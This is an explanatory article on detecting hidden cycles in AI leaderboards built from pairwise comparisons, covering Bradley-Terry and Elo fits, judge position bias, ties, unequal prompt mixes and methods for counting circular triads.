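# Detecting hidden cycles in AI capability and safety rankings built from pairwise comparisons

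## What a pairwise ranking assumes and what a cycle is

A pairwise ranking orders competitors by the results of head-to-head comparisons. Chess federations have ranked players this way for over sixty years, and since 2023 it has become one of the standard ways to rank AI language models. Two models answer the same prompt, and a judge (a person or another AI model) picks the better answer. A statistical procedure then turns thousands or millions of these judgments into one score per model, and the leaderboard lists the models in order of score.

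If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, a ranking that gives each model one score must place A above C, which implies that A usually beats C. But C may usually beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. The three models then form a cycle, a chain of majority wins that returns to its start, and no set of scores can reproduce it. Results without cycles are transitive; statisticians and ecologists call the presence of cycles intransitivity. In practice, the top model on a leaderboard may regularly lose to one several places down, and the scores would not show it.

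### Current uses

The best-known AI leaderboard of this kind started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena and has been called Arena since January 2026. Users type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards the ranking.

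Other leaderboards use AI models as the voters. In the AA-Briefcase test, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes, AI agents work through simulated office projects, and an AI judge drawn from a panel of three compares two agents' files for depth of analysis or for presentation. Game tournaments need no judge, since the rules decide who won. Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle run one called Game Arena, which began with chess and, as Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced, now includes poker and the bluffing game Werewolf. Its chess ranking rests on more than a hundred matches between every pair of models, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. Red-teaming contests, in which attackers try to make a model break its rules, yield the same sort of data when the organisers pair attackers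 with defending models. (Attackers there never meet each other, so the smallest possible cycle has four members.)

Some safety rankings score each model on its own record instead of comparing models in pairs. The Alignment Index, which Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says launched in October 2026, draws on signs of failure in real agent sessions, such as unauthorized actions. Rankings like this contain no head-to-head results, so they have no cycles of this kind.

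### From a comparison table to a list of scores

A pairwise ranking is built from a comparison table, which records how often each model beat each of the others. The table below is an invented example with five models, A to E. Each pair has 200 decisive comparisons, meaning ones that did not end in a tie. Each cell gives the row model's result against the column model, first as log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds of winning) and then as a win rate. Log-odds of 0 mean the two models won equally often, and positive values mean the row model won more often.

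| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.8 (69%) | 1.2 (77%) | 1.6 (83%) | −0.4 (40%) |
| **B** | −0.8 (31%) | – | 0.4 (60%) | 0.8 (69%) | 1.2 (77%) |
| **C** | −1.2 (23%) | −0.4 (40%) | – | 0.4 (60%) | 0.8 (69%) |
| **D** | −1.6 (17%) | −0.8 (31%) | −0.4 (40%) | – | 0.4 (60%) |
| **E** | 0.4 (60%) | −1.2 (23%) | −0.8 (31%) | −0.4 (40%) | – |

The usual way to get from such a table to a leaderboard is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor $i$ one score $s_i$ and derives every win probability from the difference of two scores:

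$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

Equivalently, the log-odds of $i$ over $j$ are $s_i-s_j$. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so only the differences between scores matter.

An analyst fits the model by finding the scores that make the observed results most probable (maximum likelihood). At the best fit, each competitor's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If all pairs have met equally often, the fitted order is therefore the order of total wins.

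Real leaderboards rarely have such even data. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site deliberately showed closely matched pairs more often, because those need more votes to separate. They then weighted each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection, to recover the scores that equal sampling would have produced. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers there found Bradley-Terry rankings accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. When they were uneven, Glicko, a rating system from e-sports, tended to give the most consistent results.

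Most AI leaderboards print their scores on the scale of the Elo rating, the one-number rating from chess. With $R$ for a rating, the Elo formula is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% win rate. It is the same curve as Bradley-Terry's in different units. One unit of natural log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points, and the log-odds of 0.4 in the table come to about 70 points. Arena calls this rescaling "purely cosmetic", which it is, though its description of the step (multiply by 400 and add 1,000) matches the chess scale only for scores in base-10 logarithms.

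A Bradley-Terry fit to the invented table, centred on 1,000, gives these ratings:

| Rank | Model | Wins in 800 | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 538 | 1102 |
| 2 | B | 474 | 1054 |
| 3 | C | 384 | 988 |
| 4 | E | 308 | 933 |
| 5 | D | 296 | 924 |

The leader, A, is 169 points ahead of fourth-placed E, so the formula predicts that A will win 73% of their comparisons. In the table, A wins 40%. E's place above D depends on its wins over A, because D beats E head to head.

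More votes would not reveal the cycle. Arena prints a rank spread beside each score, showing the best and worst rank the model could have, given the confidence intervals on all the scores. The spread is a good guard against luck, and more data narrows it, but E still beats A at the same rate.

On the real Arena leaderboard in early September 2026, the top two text models scored 1507 and 1505, and the whole top ten scored 1492 or above, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology outlet. At most 15 points separated any two of these models, and a 15-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 52%. Among models that close together, a lower-ranked one needs only a slight edge in some matchup to beat a higher-ranked one. An upset like E's, across 169 points, departs much further from the scores.

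### Sequential Elo and the Bradley-Terry fit

The word "Elo" also names a procedure, and here the difference is more than units. Under sequential Elo updating, each player carries a current rating, and every game changes it:

$$R'_A = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

$S_A$ is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), $E_A$ is the win probability from the formula above, and $K$ sets how far one game can move a rating. With $K=4$, a model rated 1100 has a win probability of 0.64 against one rated 1000, so if it loses, it drops about 2.6 points and its opponent gains the same.

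This suits chess players, who improve and decline, because recent games count for more than old ones. It suits fixed AI models less well. A blogger writing as realcwl notes that Chatbot Arena started with $K=4$, and that running the calculation over the votes in reverse order gives a quite different ranking. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, first dealt with the instability by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and combining the ratings. It then switched to a Bradley-Terry fit, which takes in all the votes at once, so their order has no effect. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the group switched because it held the full history of votes and most of the models did not change. People still call Bradley-Terry scores "Elo scores".

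Cycles make the order problem worse. If A and E from the invented table played only each other for a long time, sequential updating would move E towards a lead of about 70 points, the gap that predicts a 60% win rate. A series of games against the whole field would then put A back ahead. Both models would appear to change in strength when neither had changed.

Switching to a Bradley-Terry fit removes that illusion but still assumes one score per model. The usual refinements do too. In May 2026, for example, Arena added a term to its fit to account for a bias towards the answer on the left in one class of votes. This term shifts the predicted odds of a comparison according to how the site presented it, but each model still has a single score.

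### Grades of transitivity

Between a perfect Bradley-Terry table and a cycle there is a good deal of room, and statisticians mark it off in grades. Take three models X, Y and Z, where X beats Y at least half the time and Y beats Z at least half the time. The grades differ in what they then require of X against Z. ("Stochastic" in their names means that the results are frequencies instead of certainties.)

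- Weak stochastic transitivity: X beats Z at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: X's win rate over Z is at least the smaller of the other two win rates.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: X's win rate over Z is at least the larger of the two.
- Additivity: the log-odds of X over Z equal the log-odds of X over Y plus those of Y over Z, no more and no less.

Each grade implies the ones above it in the list. If X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 70% of the time, which grades hold depends on how often X beats Z.

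| X beats Z | Strictest grade met | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | Additive | Odds of 3 to 2 times odds of 7 to 3 make 7 to 2, or 78% |
| 90% | Strong | Above 70%, but more lopsided than any scores allow |
| 65% | Moderate | At least 60%, but under 70% |
| 55% | Weak | At least half, but under 60% |
| 45% | None | Z beats X, which closes a cycle |

A table meets a grade of transitivity only if every set of three models in it does. Bradley-Terry assumes additivity, the strictest of the four grades, while a cycle appears only when the weak grade fails. A table can therefore violate the assumption behind its leaderboard without containing a cycle.

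That can make the fitted ranking wrong even when every majority prefers the better item. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, constructs an example with three items, where X beats Y 60% of the time, X beats Z 60% of the time, and Y beats Z 88% of the time. X wins both its matchups, but a Bradley-Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair puts Y first, because Y's average win rate is 64% and X's is 60%. These results meet the moderate grade and fail the strong one. Xing explains that they could arise because judges notice some differences more easily than others. In this example X is the best item and Z the worst, but Y's advantage over Z is easy to see.

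### When one score per model fits exactly

The exact condition for one score per model to work is short: the log-odds around every closed loop must sum to zero. Xing states it for any set of items that comparisons link together, directly or through others, provided no win probability is exactly 0 or 1 (a model that never loses would have infinite log-odds). Scores that reproduce every result then exist if and only if, for every loop $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_K$ that returns to $i_1$,

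$$\ell_{i_1 i_2}+\ell_{i_2 i_3}+\dots+\ell_{i_K i_1}=0$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the log-odds of $i$ over $j$, and $\ell_{ji}=-\ell_{ij}$.

If scores exist, the log-odds around a loop through X, Y and Z sum to $(s_X-s_Y)+(s_Y-s_Z)+(s_Z-s_X)$, which is zero because every score cancels. Conversely, suppose every loop sums to zero. We can give one model a score of 0 and follow the comparisons outwards, subtracting the log-odds at each step to get the next model's score. Any two routes to the same model give it the same score, because following one route out and the other back makes a loop, which sums to zero.

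In the invented table, the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.8 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0, and so does every other loop that avoids the pairing of A with E. The loop from A to B to E and back to A gives 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.4, as does every other loop that includes the step from E to A. The nine results other than A against E fit one set of scores perfectly. Under those scores, A's log-odds over E would be 2.0, a win rate of 88%, but the observed log-odds are −0.4. That one result creates the cycle in which A beats B, B beats E and E beats A.

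Checking loops of three models is enough when every pair has been compared, because longer loops are built out of them. If many pairs have never been compared, longer loops need checking too. The number of independent loops is the number of compared pairs minus the number of models plus one, which is 10 − 5 + 1 = 6 for the invented table.

A non-zero loop sum means that one score per model cannot reproduce the results, but it does not establish a cycle. A cycle requires a majority win in the same direction at every step around the loop. Xing's three items have no cycle, yet their loop sum is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, nearly as much as the 2.4 above. In real data, chance alone also pushes loop sums away from zero, so only a statistical test can tell a real misfit from the noise of a small sample.

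Xing points out that every loop can sum to zero even when judges consistently prefer concise answers or familiar formats, if that preference adds a fixed bonus to each model's score. The scores would then predict the votes perfectly while partly measuring concision or format.

### Two meanings of "exploitable"

A model is exploitable if an opponent chosen or trained against it can beat it more often than you would expect from its rank. In the invented table, A's worst matchup is E, which it beats 40% of the time. In a game tournament, a rival who knows this can enter E and expect to beat A, the favourite. On a leaderboard of human votes, E "beats" A when readers prefer E's answers in side-by-side comparisons. They may prefer them for their tone or length, and their preference doesn't give E any control over A.

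A ranking is exploitable in a different sense, because someone can change it by changing which models are entered. Suppose a developer submits an exact copy of E under another name, and every pair again meets 200 times. B now has 628 wins to A's 618 and takes first place, although A still beats B 69% of the time. In an additive table, the copy would have changed nothing, since the old scores would still fit every pair. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tried this tactic on a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes. They added ten copies of whichever existing model most helped the model they wanted to promote. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th.

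A ranking can have one of these weaknesses without the other. Xing's three items contain no cycle and X loses to neither of the others, yet Y ranks first when Z is included and X ranks first when Z is removed. A leaderboard may also be easy to change simply because its margins are thin. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports that reversing three well-chosen votes out of 57,477 changed the top model on one set of Arena data, but this doesn't show whether the old leader had an opponent it could not beat.

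## Collecting comparisons so that a cycle says something about the models

In the invented table, A beats B, B beats E and E beats A. This cycle may reflect real differences between the models, since E may be good at exactly the things A does badly. But the same numbers could come from a judge who favours the answer on the left, a different mix of prompts in the comparisons between A and E, or an update to E halfway through the test. More votes collected in the same way would make the cycle look more certain without ruling out these other causes.

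### Order of presentation

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Suppose models P, Q and R are equally good, and the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time. If P always appears before Q, Q before R, and R before P, the table will show a cycle with a 60% win rate at every step. If each pair always appears in alphabetical order, the same bias produces a false ranking with P on top and no cycle, so the absence of cycles doesn't rule out position bias.

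Random order cancels the bias on average, but each comparison still depends partly on which answer happened to come first. A better remedy is position switching, or asking the judge about every pair of answers in both orders. The result can then depend on how one combines the two replies, because an AI judge produces a probability for each verdict as well as a verdict. Suppose it gives P's answer a 90% chance of being better when P comes first and 40% when P comes second. Picking a winner in each order produces a tie, but averaging the probabilities first gives P 65% and the win. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B as judge, averaging first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

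Counting how often the winner changes when the two answers swap places is a check for position bias. Human voters usually see each pair only once, so the closest substitute for their votes is to add a term to the statistical model that estimates the effect of appearing on the left, as Arena does.

### Contradictory verdicts from AI judges

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI judges contradict themselves. It used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of one fixed baseline model. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare all 20 models with each other instead, judging each pair of answers twice in each order and averaging the four probabilities. They looked more closely at four sets of three models, some evenly matched and some not, and repeated the judging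 of those sets with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo.

They used two measures. The first is the share of instructions on which the three preferences contradict each other, counting any probability from 47.5% to 52.5% as a tie. The second is the average distance between each pair's observed result and the result predicted from the other two pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. This distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when prediction and observation agree and positive for any departure from additivity, whether or not there is a cycle.

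The table gives the share of instructions with contradictory preferences, with and without the tie band.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with band | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (far apart) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
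| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first two close) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With the band, GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself on 4 to 8% of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo on about 21 to 23%. GPT-4-Turbo also scored lower on the distance measure, at 0.11 to 0.14 against 0.26 to 0.27. But the band inflates the counts. Suppose P's answer beats Q's with probability 52%, Q's beats R's with 52%, and P's beats R's with 54%. One score per answer fits all three probabilities, but the rule records two ties and a win and counts that as a contradiction. Without the band, essentially only outright cycles count as contradictions, and the two judges' results are similar.

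GPT-3.5-Turbo had so many near-ties because it mostly judged answers by their position. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts flipped when the answers swapped places, and averaging the two orders then gave a result close to 50%. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a bias toward long answers, determined whatever preference remained after averaging. A judge with such a bias can be very consistent, because answers can be ranked by length, but its verdicts can still tell you little about quality.

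Nearly all of GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions also occurred alongside position bias. In the most evenly matched set, 68 instructions produced a contradiction, and in 67 of those at least one verdict changed with the order of the answers. Of the 217 instructions where all three verdicts held in both orders, only one produced a contradiction. Xu and colleagues take such remaining contradictions as evidence that a judge's own criteria can be cyclic when answers are close. That may be right, but one case in 217 is weak evidence. Compared with using a single random order, position switching cut GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17 to 44%. It slightly raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's because it turned so many of that judge's verdicts into near-ties.

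Averaged over all instructions, the results contained no outright cycle in any of the 1,140 possible sets of three models. When Xu and colleagues kept only one randomly chosen call per comparison, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Contradictions on single instructions mostly cancel out, and they affect the averages only when they lean the same way. The averages still weren't quite additive. GPT-4-Turbo drew level with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72% (with GPT-4-Turbo judging its own answers).

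Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four mid-sized models judge eight machine-written summaries of each of 30 documents. Each model compared the summaries in pairs, separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. On coherence, the share of triples that formed a cycle was 0.8% for Llama-3.1-70B, 1.4% for GPT-4o-mini, 2.2% for Qwen-2.5-72B and 4.1% for Mistral-Small-3.1. Yet 33 to 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the quality being judged.

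Those figures are more consistent than they look. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so a rate of 0.8% means nearly one cycle for every two documents. If cycles fell at random, about 36% of documents would have at least one, close to the 33% observed for Llama-3.1-70B. For Mistral-Small-3.1, the same calculation predicts 90%, but the actual figure was 50%, so its cycles were concentrated in certain documents. On the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, while random choices would produce an average of 14. Gupta and Kumar asked about each pair three times, which can't be split evenly between the two orders, so some of these cycles may again be due to position bias.

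In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models decide which of two homeless households, or which of two emergency patients, should get priority. Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next. Pokharel and colleagues explain that a judge can have either kind of reliability without the other. A judge that picks a random order at the start of each run and sticks to it produces no cycles, but its rankings from different runs are unrelated. A judge with fixed contradictory opinions reproduces the same cycle every time. So a cycle that reappears when you rerun the same judge may still come from the judge rather than from the models being compared.

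Asking a judge to reason before it answers doesn't seem to help. In the most evenly matched set, it raised GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions from 68 to 153, even though fewer verdicts flipped when the order of the answers was swapped. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning pushes a judge's probabilities towards 0 or 1. When such a verdict does flip, the two orders cancel out, leaving no slight preference to break the tie, which would explain the rise. Giving the judge a checklist of things to look for lowered the count slightly, from 68 to 64.

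Stronger judges have reduced part of the problem. GPT-4-Turbo depended on position far less than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, and in Gupta and Kumar's test the smallest judge of known size did worst. But GPT-4-Turbo was no better at avoiding outright cycles than GPT-3.5-Turbo, and it contradicted itself most often when models were close in quality, as they usually are at the top of a leaderboard. All the judges whose versions these studies name date from early 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates can't be assumed to hold for the judges of late 2026.

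### Ties

The model with more wins than losses stays ahead whether an analyst drops ties or counts each as half a win, but half-wins shrink its lead. A model with 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties has a win rate of 67% without the ties and 60% with half-wins, so its log-odds fall from 0.69 to 0.41. Ties made up 31% of the Arena votes that Xing analysed. If some pairs tie more often than others, half-wins can shrink the log-odds unevenly and move loop sums away from zero, even when the log-odds from decisive votes are additive.

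Counting a tie as a win can create a false cycle. If answer P beats Q, Q beats R, and P and R tie, breaking the tie in R's favour closes a cycle. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as a win for both answers, then reports the share of answers that are in any cycle. With Qwen2.5-Max as judge, that share was 67.96%. All three answers in the example would count, as would every answer in a longer cycle, so the figure isn't comparable with Gupta and Kumar's 0.8 to 4.1% of triples. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller judge on verdicts after removing the contradictory ones. Its verdicts put 50% of answers in cycles, compared with 64% when it was trained on the unfiltered verdicts, but its agreement with human judges was only 0.6% higher.

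The remedy is to record ties separately and to call a loop a cycle only if every step has more wins than losses. Analysts can also compute the loop sums once without ties and once with each tie counted as half a win. If the sums change a lot, the misfit depends on the ties.

It may also be better not to offer an AI judge a tie option. When Xu and colleagues added one to the prompt that asked for reasoning, contradictions without the band rose from 47 to 92. With the band, they fell from 153 to 144. Much of the rise without the band therefore probably consists of near-ties that the judge now declared as ties.

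### Averages over tasks and criteria

A cycle can also appear when parts that contain no cycles are combined. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with the following scores for three models on three types of task.

| Model | Task type 1 | Task type 2 | Task type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

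P beats R on task types 1 and 2, R beats Q on types 1 and 3, and Q beats P on types 2 and 3. If the winner of each pairing is the model that does better on most task types, the three form a cycle, even though the ranking within each type is consistent. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, with voters in place of task types. Hamm and Zhang are concerned with systems that rewrite their own prompts. If such a system keeps any rewrite that wins on most task types, it could replace P with Q, Q with R and R with P forever. If it keeps only rewrites that raise the average score, it would make none of these replacements, because all three average 0.6.

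The same thing happens when a leaderboard pools votes. Suppose the log-odds between two models on each task type are ten times the difference in their scores, so that within each type, one score per model fits the results exactly. P then beats R 95% of the time on types 1 and 2 and 0.2% of the time on type 3. With equal numbers of each type, P wins 64% overall, and the same calculation gives R 64% against Q and Q 64% against P. Pooling votes from groups with different tastes can also produce a cycle.

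Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for such cycles in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. They used published results for 23 language models, which include speed and length as well as accuracy, and let each measure vote for the model that did better on it. They found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. On formal logic, for instance, the measures gave these results:

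| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Fifty-one of the 57 subjects had a cycle, but a single cycle was enough for a subject to count. Gordienko and colleagues tried all 20 combinations of three measures out of six, and 23 models make 1,771 sets of three, so each subject had up to 35,420 chances to produce a cycle. In a separate test on many smaller selections of models and measures, they found no contradiction in about 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

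Such a cycle also means something different from a head-to-head cycle. Each model sat the exam alone, and GPT-3.5 "beats" GPT-4 only because it does better on two measures of economy and worse on one of accuracy. No opponent caused GPT-4 to do worse, so there is no weakness for a rival to exploit. Giving accuracy more weight than the other two measures combined puts GPT-4 first and removes the cycle. In a head-to-head cycle, E wins most of its direct comparisons with A, and reweighting the measures would not change that result.

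### Unequal prompt mixes

Pooling can do more damage when pairs of models face different prompts. Suppose that on coding tasks P beats Q 70% of the time, Q beats R 70% of the time, and P beats R 84% of the time, which is additive, and that on writing tasks all three results are exactly reversed. If every pair gets the same mix of tasks, no cycle is possible. The order is P, Q, R when there is more coding and R, Q, P when there is more writing, and every pair is even when the shares are equal.

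If 80% of the prompts for P against Q and for Q against R are coding, but only 20% of those for P against R are, then P beats Q 62% of the time, Q beats R 62% of the time, and R beats P 71% of the time. This cycle comes entirely from which prompts each pair received. It could easily arise on a public site if users' interests shift and different pairs of models are available at different times.

The simplest remedy is to have every model answer the same prompts, as in AlpacaEval and MMLU. Where that isn't possible, an analyst can label each prompt by type, compare the mix of types across pairs of models, and reweight all pairs to a common mix. If reweighting removes a cycle, the cycle came from the sampling. A cycle that remains may still come from pooling, as with the three task types above, and the analyst has to look at each type separately to find out.

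### Uneven attention

Even with one type of prompt and one group of judges, people don't examine every pair equally closely. Xing describes this with a formula for the log-odds of answer $i$ over answer $j$:

$$\ell_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+\beta_{ij}\,(q_i-q_j)$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality a judge would find after careful study, $\beta_{ij} \ge 0$ is the attention the judge gives to that pair, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a bias unrelated to quality, such as a preference for neat formatting.

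Without such a pull, uneven attention can keep log-odds from adding up, but it can't produce a cycle. Attention multiplies the quality difference by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign, so the majority still prefers the better answer in every comparison. Together, uneven attention and the pull can produce a cycle. Suppose answers U, V and W have qualities 2, 1 and 0, and formatting adds 0, 0.5 and 1. Attention is 1 when judges compare U with V or V with W, and 0.1 when they compare U with W.

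- U over V: 1 × (2 − 1) + (0 − 0.5) = 0.5, so U wins 62% of the time.
- V over W: 1 × (1 − 0) + (0.5 − 1) = 0.5, so V wins 62% of the time.
- U over W: 0.1 × (2 − 0) + (0 − 1) = −0.8, so W wins 69% of the time.

If judges gave all three pairs their full attention, the last figure would be +1.0 and the log-odds would be additive. Judges can overlook the largest difference in quality when the pair is hard to compare. U and V might take similar approaches to a problem, as might V and W, so that any slip stands out side by side. U and W might have so little in common that a reader would have to check each from scratch. If W contains a subtle error in a polished layout, many readers will miss it.

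Collecting more votes doesn't fix this, because the U–W majority is wrong and a larger sample only makes it more certain. Even when there is no pull, Xing shows that the number of votes needed to tell which answer is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times the votes. It helps to make the hidden difference easier to see, for example by running the code, giving judges sources to check against, or paying them to take longer. Putting the answers into the same format removes part of the pull.

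Votes alone can't show which pairs got too little attention, because an even split may mean that two answers are equally good or that judges missed the difference. Decision times can help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, but a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference. This was a visual task, so times for judging essays may not follow the same pattern. A more direct check is to give some of the suspect pairs to judges with more time and better tools, and see whether the majority changes.

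Xing also found more cyclic structure in Arena votes than noise would produce (a later section describes the test). The excess is consistent with uneven attention, but those votes pool many kinds of prompts and voters, which could have the same effect.

### Missing and thinly sampled pairs

A cycle can go undetected because nobody collected the comparison that would close it. Without the A–E comparisons, the invented table would contain no cycle, and its other results would give no reason to expect that E beats A.

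In the extreme case, every model is compared only with a fixed baseline. Twenty models, including the baseline, then give 19 pairings and 19 − 20 + 1 = 0 independent loops, so the table can't contain a cycle whatever the models are like. The misfit shows up instead as rankings that change with the baseline. When Xu and colleagues ranked their 20 models against each possible baseline in turn, only 20% of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings. They also propose a tournament that needs fewer comparisons, placing a new model in a field of 20 after five pairings, mostly against the models closest to its current score. It tracked human rankings about as well as the full tournament did, but a pair as far apart as A and E might never be compared.

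Collecting too few votes per pair tends to create false cycles instead. If a model's true win rate against another is 60%, the majority of five votes will favor the wrong model 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% of the time for 100 votes. But a strict minimum can exclude most pairs. After dropping ties and every pair with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 74 of the 496 possible pairs among 32 Arena models. A sensible plan is to set the minimum in advance and reserve some votes for pairs that look too lopsided to be interesting.

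One can estimate how common cycles are in an incomplete table by using only the triples in which all three pairs have been compared. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased if pairs are missing at random. But if only half the pairs have been compared, only about one triple in eight is complete. The method also fails when organisers favour close matches, as Chatbot Arena did. Closely matched models are more likely to form cycles, so the estimate would probably be too high.

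### Models that change under the same name

Providers often update a model without changing its name. In the invented table, suppose E was compared with B, C and D in March and with A in June, and its provider improved it in between. An update that raised E by 2.4 in log-odds, or 417 Elo points, would produce exactly the numbers in the table. There would be no cycle in either month, because E would rank last in March and first in June. Few silent updates are that large, but models as closely ranked as Arena's top ten could change places after a very small one.

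The remedy is to record the exact version with every comparison and to treat each version as a separate competitor. If the judge is an AI model, its versions should also be recorded and kept separate. When a provider doesn't disclose versions, evaluators can check for changes by occasionally repeating an old pairing with the same prompts. In the example, rerunning B against E in June would settle the matter, because a win for E would mean that E has changed.

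### Tracing a cycle to the judge, the prompts or the models

Finding the source of a cycle usually requires a small new experiment, because old votes mix several causes. For A, B and E, this means rerunning three pairings on 200 shared prompts, with the responses shown in both orders, for a total of 1,200 judgments per judge.

1. **Split the data.** Search for cycles in the votes on half of the prompts, then see whether each one reappears in the other half. Split by prompt and not by vote, since votes on the same prompt share its quirks. A cycle that appears in only one half is probably luck.
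2. **Rerun the pairings together.** Use fixed versions and the same prompts for all three pairs. If the cycle disappears, reweight the old votes to a common mix of prompts. If it disappears there too, the unequal mix was to blame; if not, suspect a change of version.
3. **Swap the order.** Judge every pair of answers both ways round and average the probabilities. If E's lead over A goes, it was position bias. In a game such as chess, the equivalent is to let each player move first equally often.
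4. **Change the judge and keep the answers.** Since the answers are identical, any difference comes from the judging. Two AI judges may share a taste for length or formatting, so at least one judge should be of another kind, such as an expert with plenty of time or a program that tests the code. A cycle that appears with only one judge belongs to that judge. Games decided by their own rules can skip this step.
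5. **Separate the task types.** If every type gives a clear order and only the pool has a cycle, the cycle comes from the mix. It is still real for anyone who uses the models on that mix, because E will go on winning most comparisons with A there. If the cycle also appears within a single type, the likeliest explanation left is the models themselves, and the answers in which E beats A are the place to look for the reason.

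## Counting the cycles in a comparison table

The simplest measure of intransitivity is the number of circular triads, or cycles of three models. Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, showed how to calculate this number using only the number of opponents each competitor beats.

1. Reduce each pair to a winner, the model that won more than half of the pair's decisive comparisons.
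2. Count the opponents each model beats, and call this number $a$. In the invented table A won 538 comparisons, but its $a$ is 3, because it beats B, C and D and loses to E.
3. Work out $a(a-1)/2$ for each model and add up the results.
4. Subtract the sum from the number of triples, which is $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ for $n$ models.

| Model | Beats | $a$ | $a(a-1)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 3 |
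| B | C, D, E | 3 | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | A | 1 | 0 |

Five models make 10 triples, and 10 − 7 leaves 3 circular triads. They are A-B-E, A-C-E and A-D-E.

The subtraction works because a triple without a cycle always has one model that beats the other two, and a circular triad has none. A model that beats $a$ opponents is the winner in $a(a-1)/2$ triples, one for each pair of those opponents. The sum therefore counts each triple without a cycle exactly once.

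Five models can form at most five circular triads. If a coin flip decided every pair, each triple would have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are cycles, as *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* points out. A random table would therefore average 2.5 circular triads. The invented table has slightly more, even though nine of its ten results fit one set of scores perfectly.

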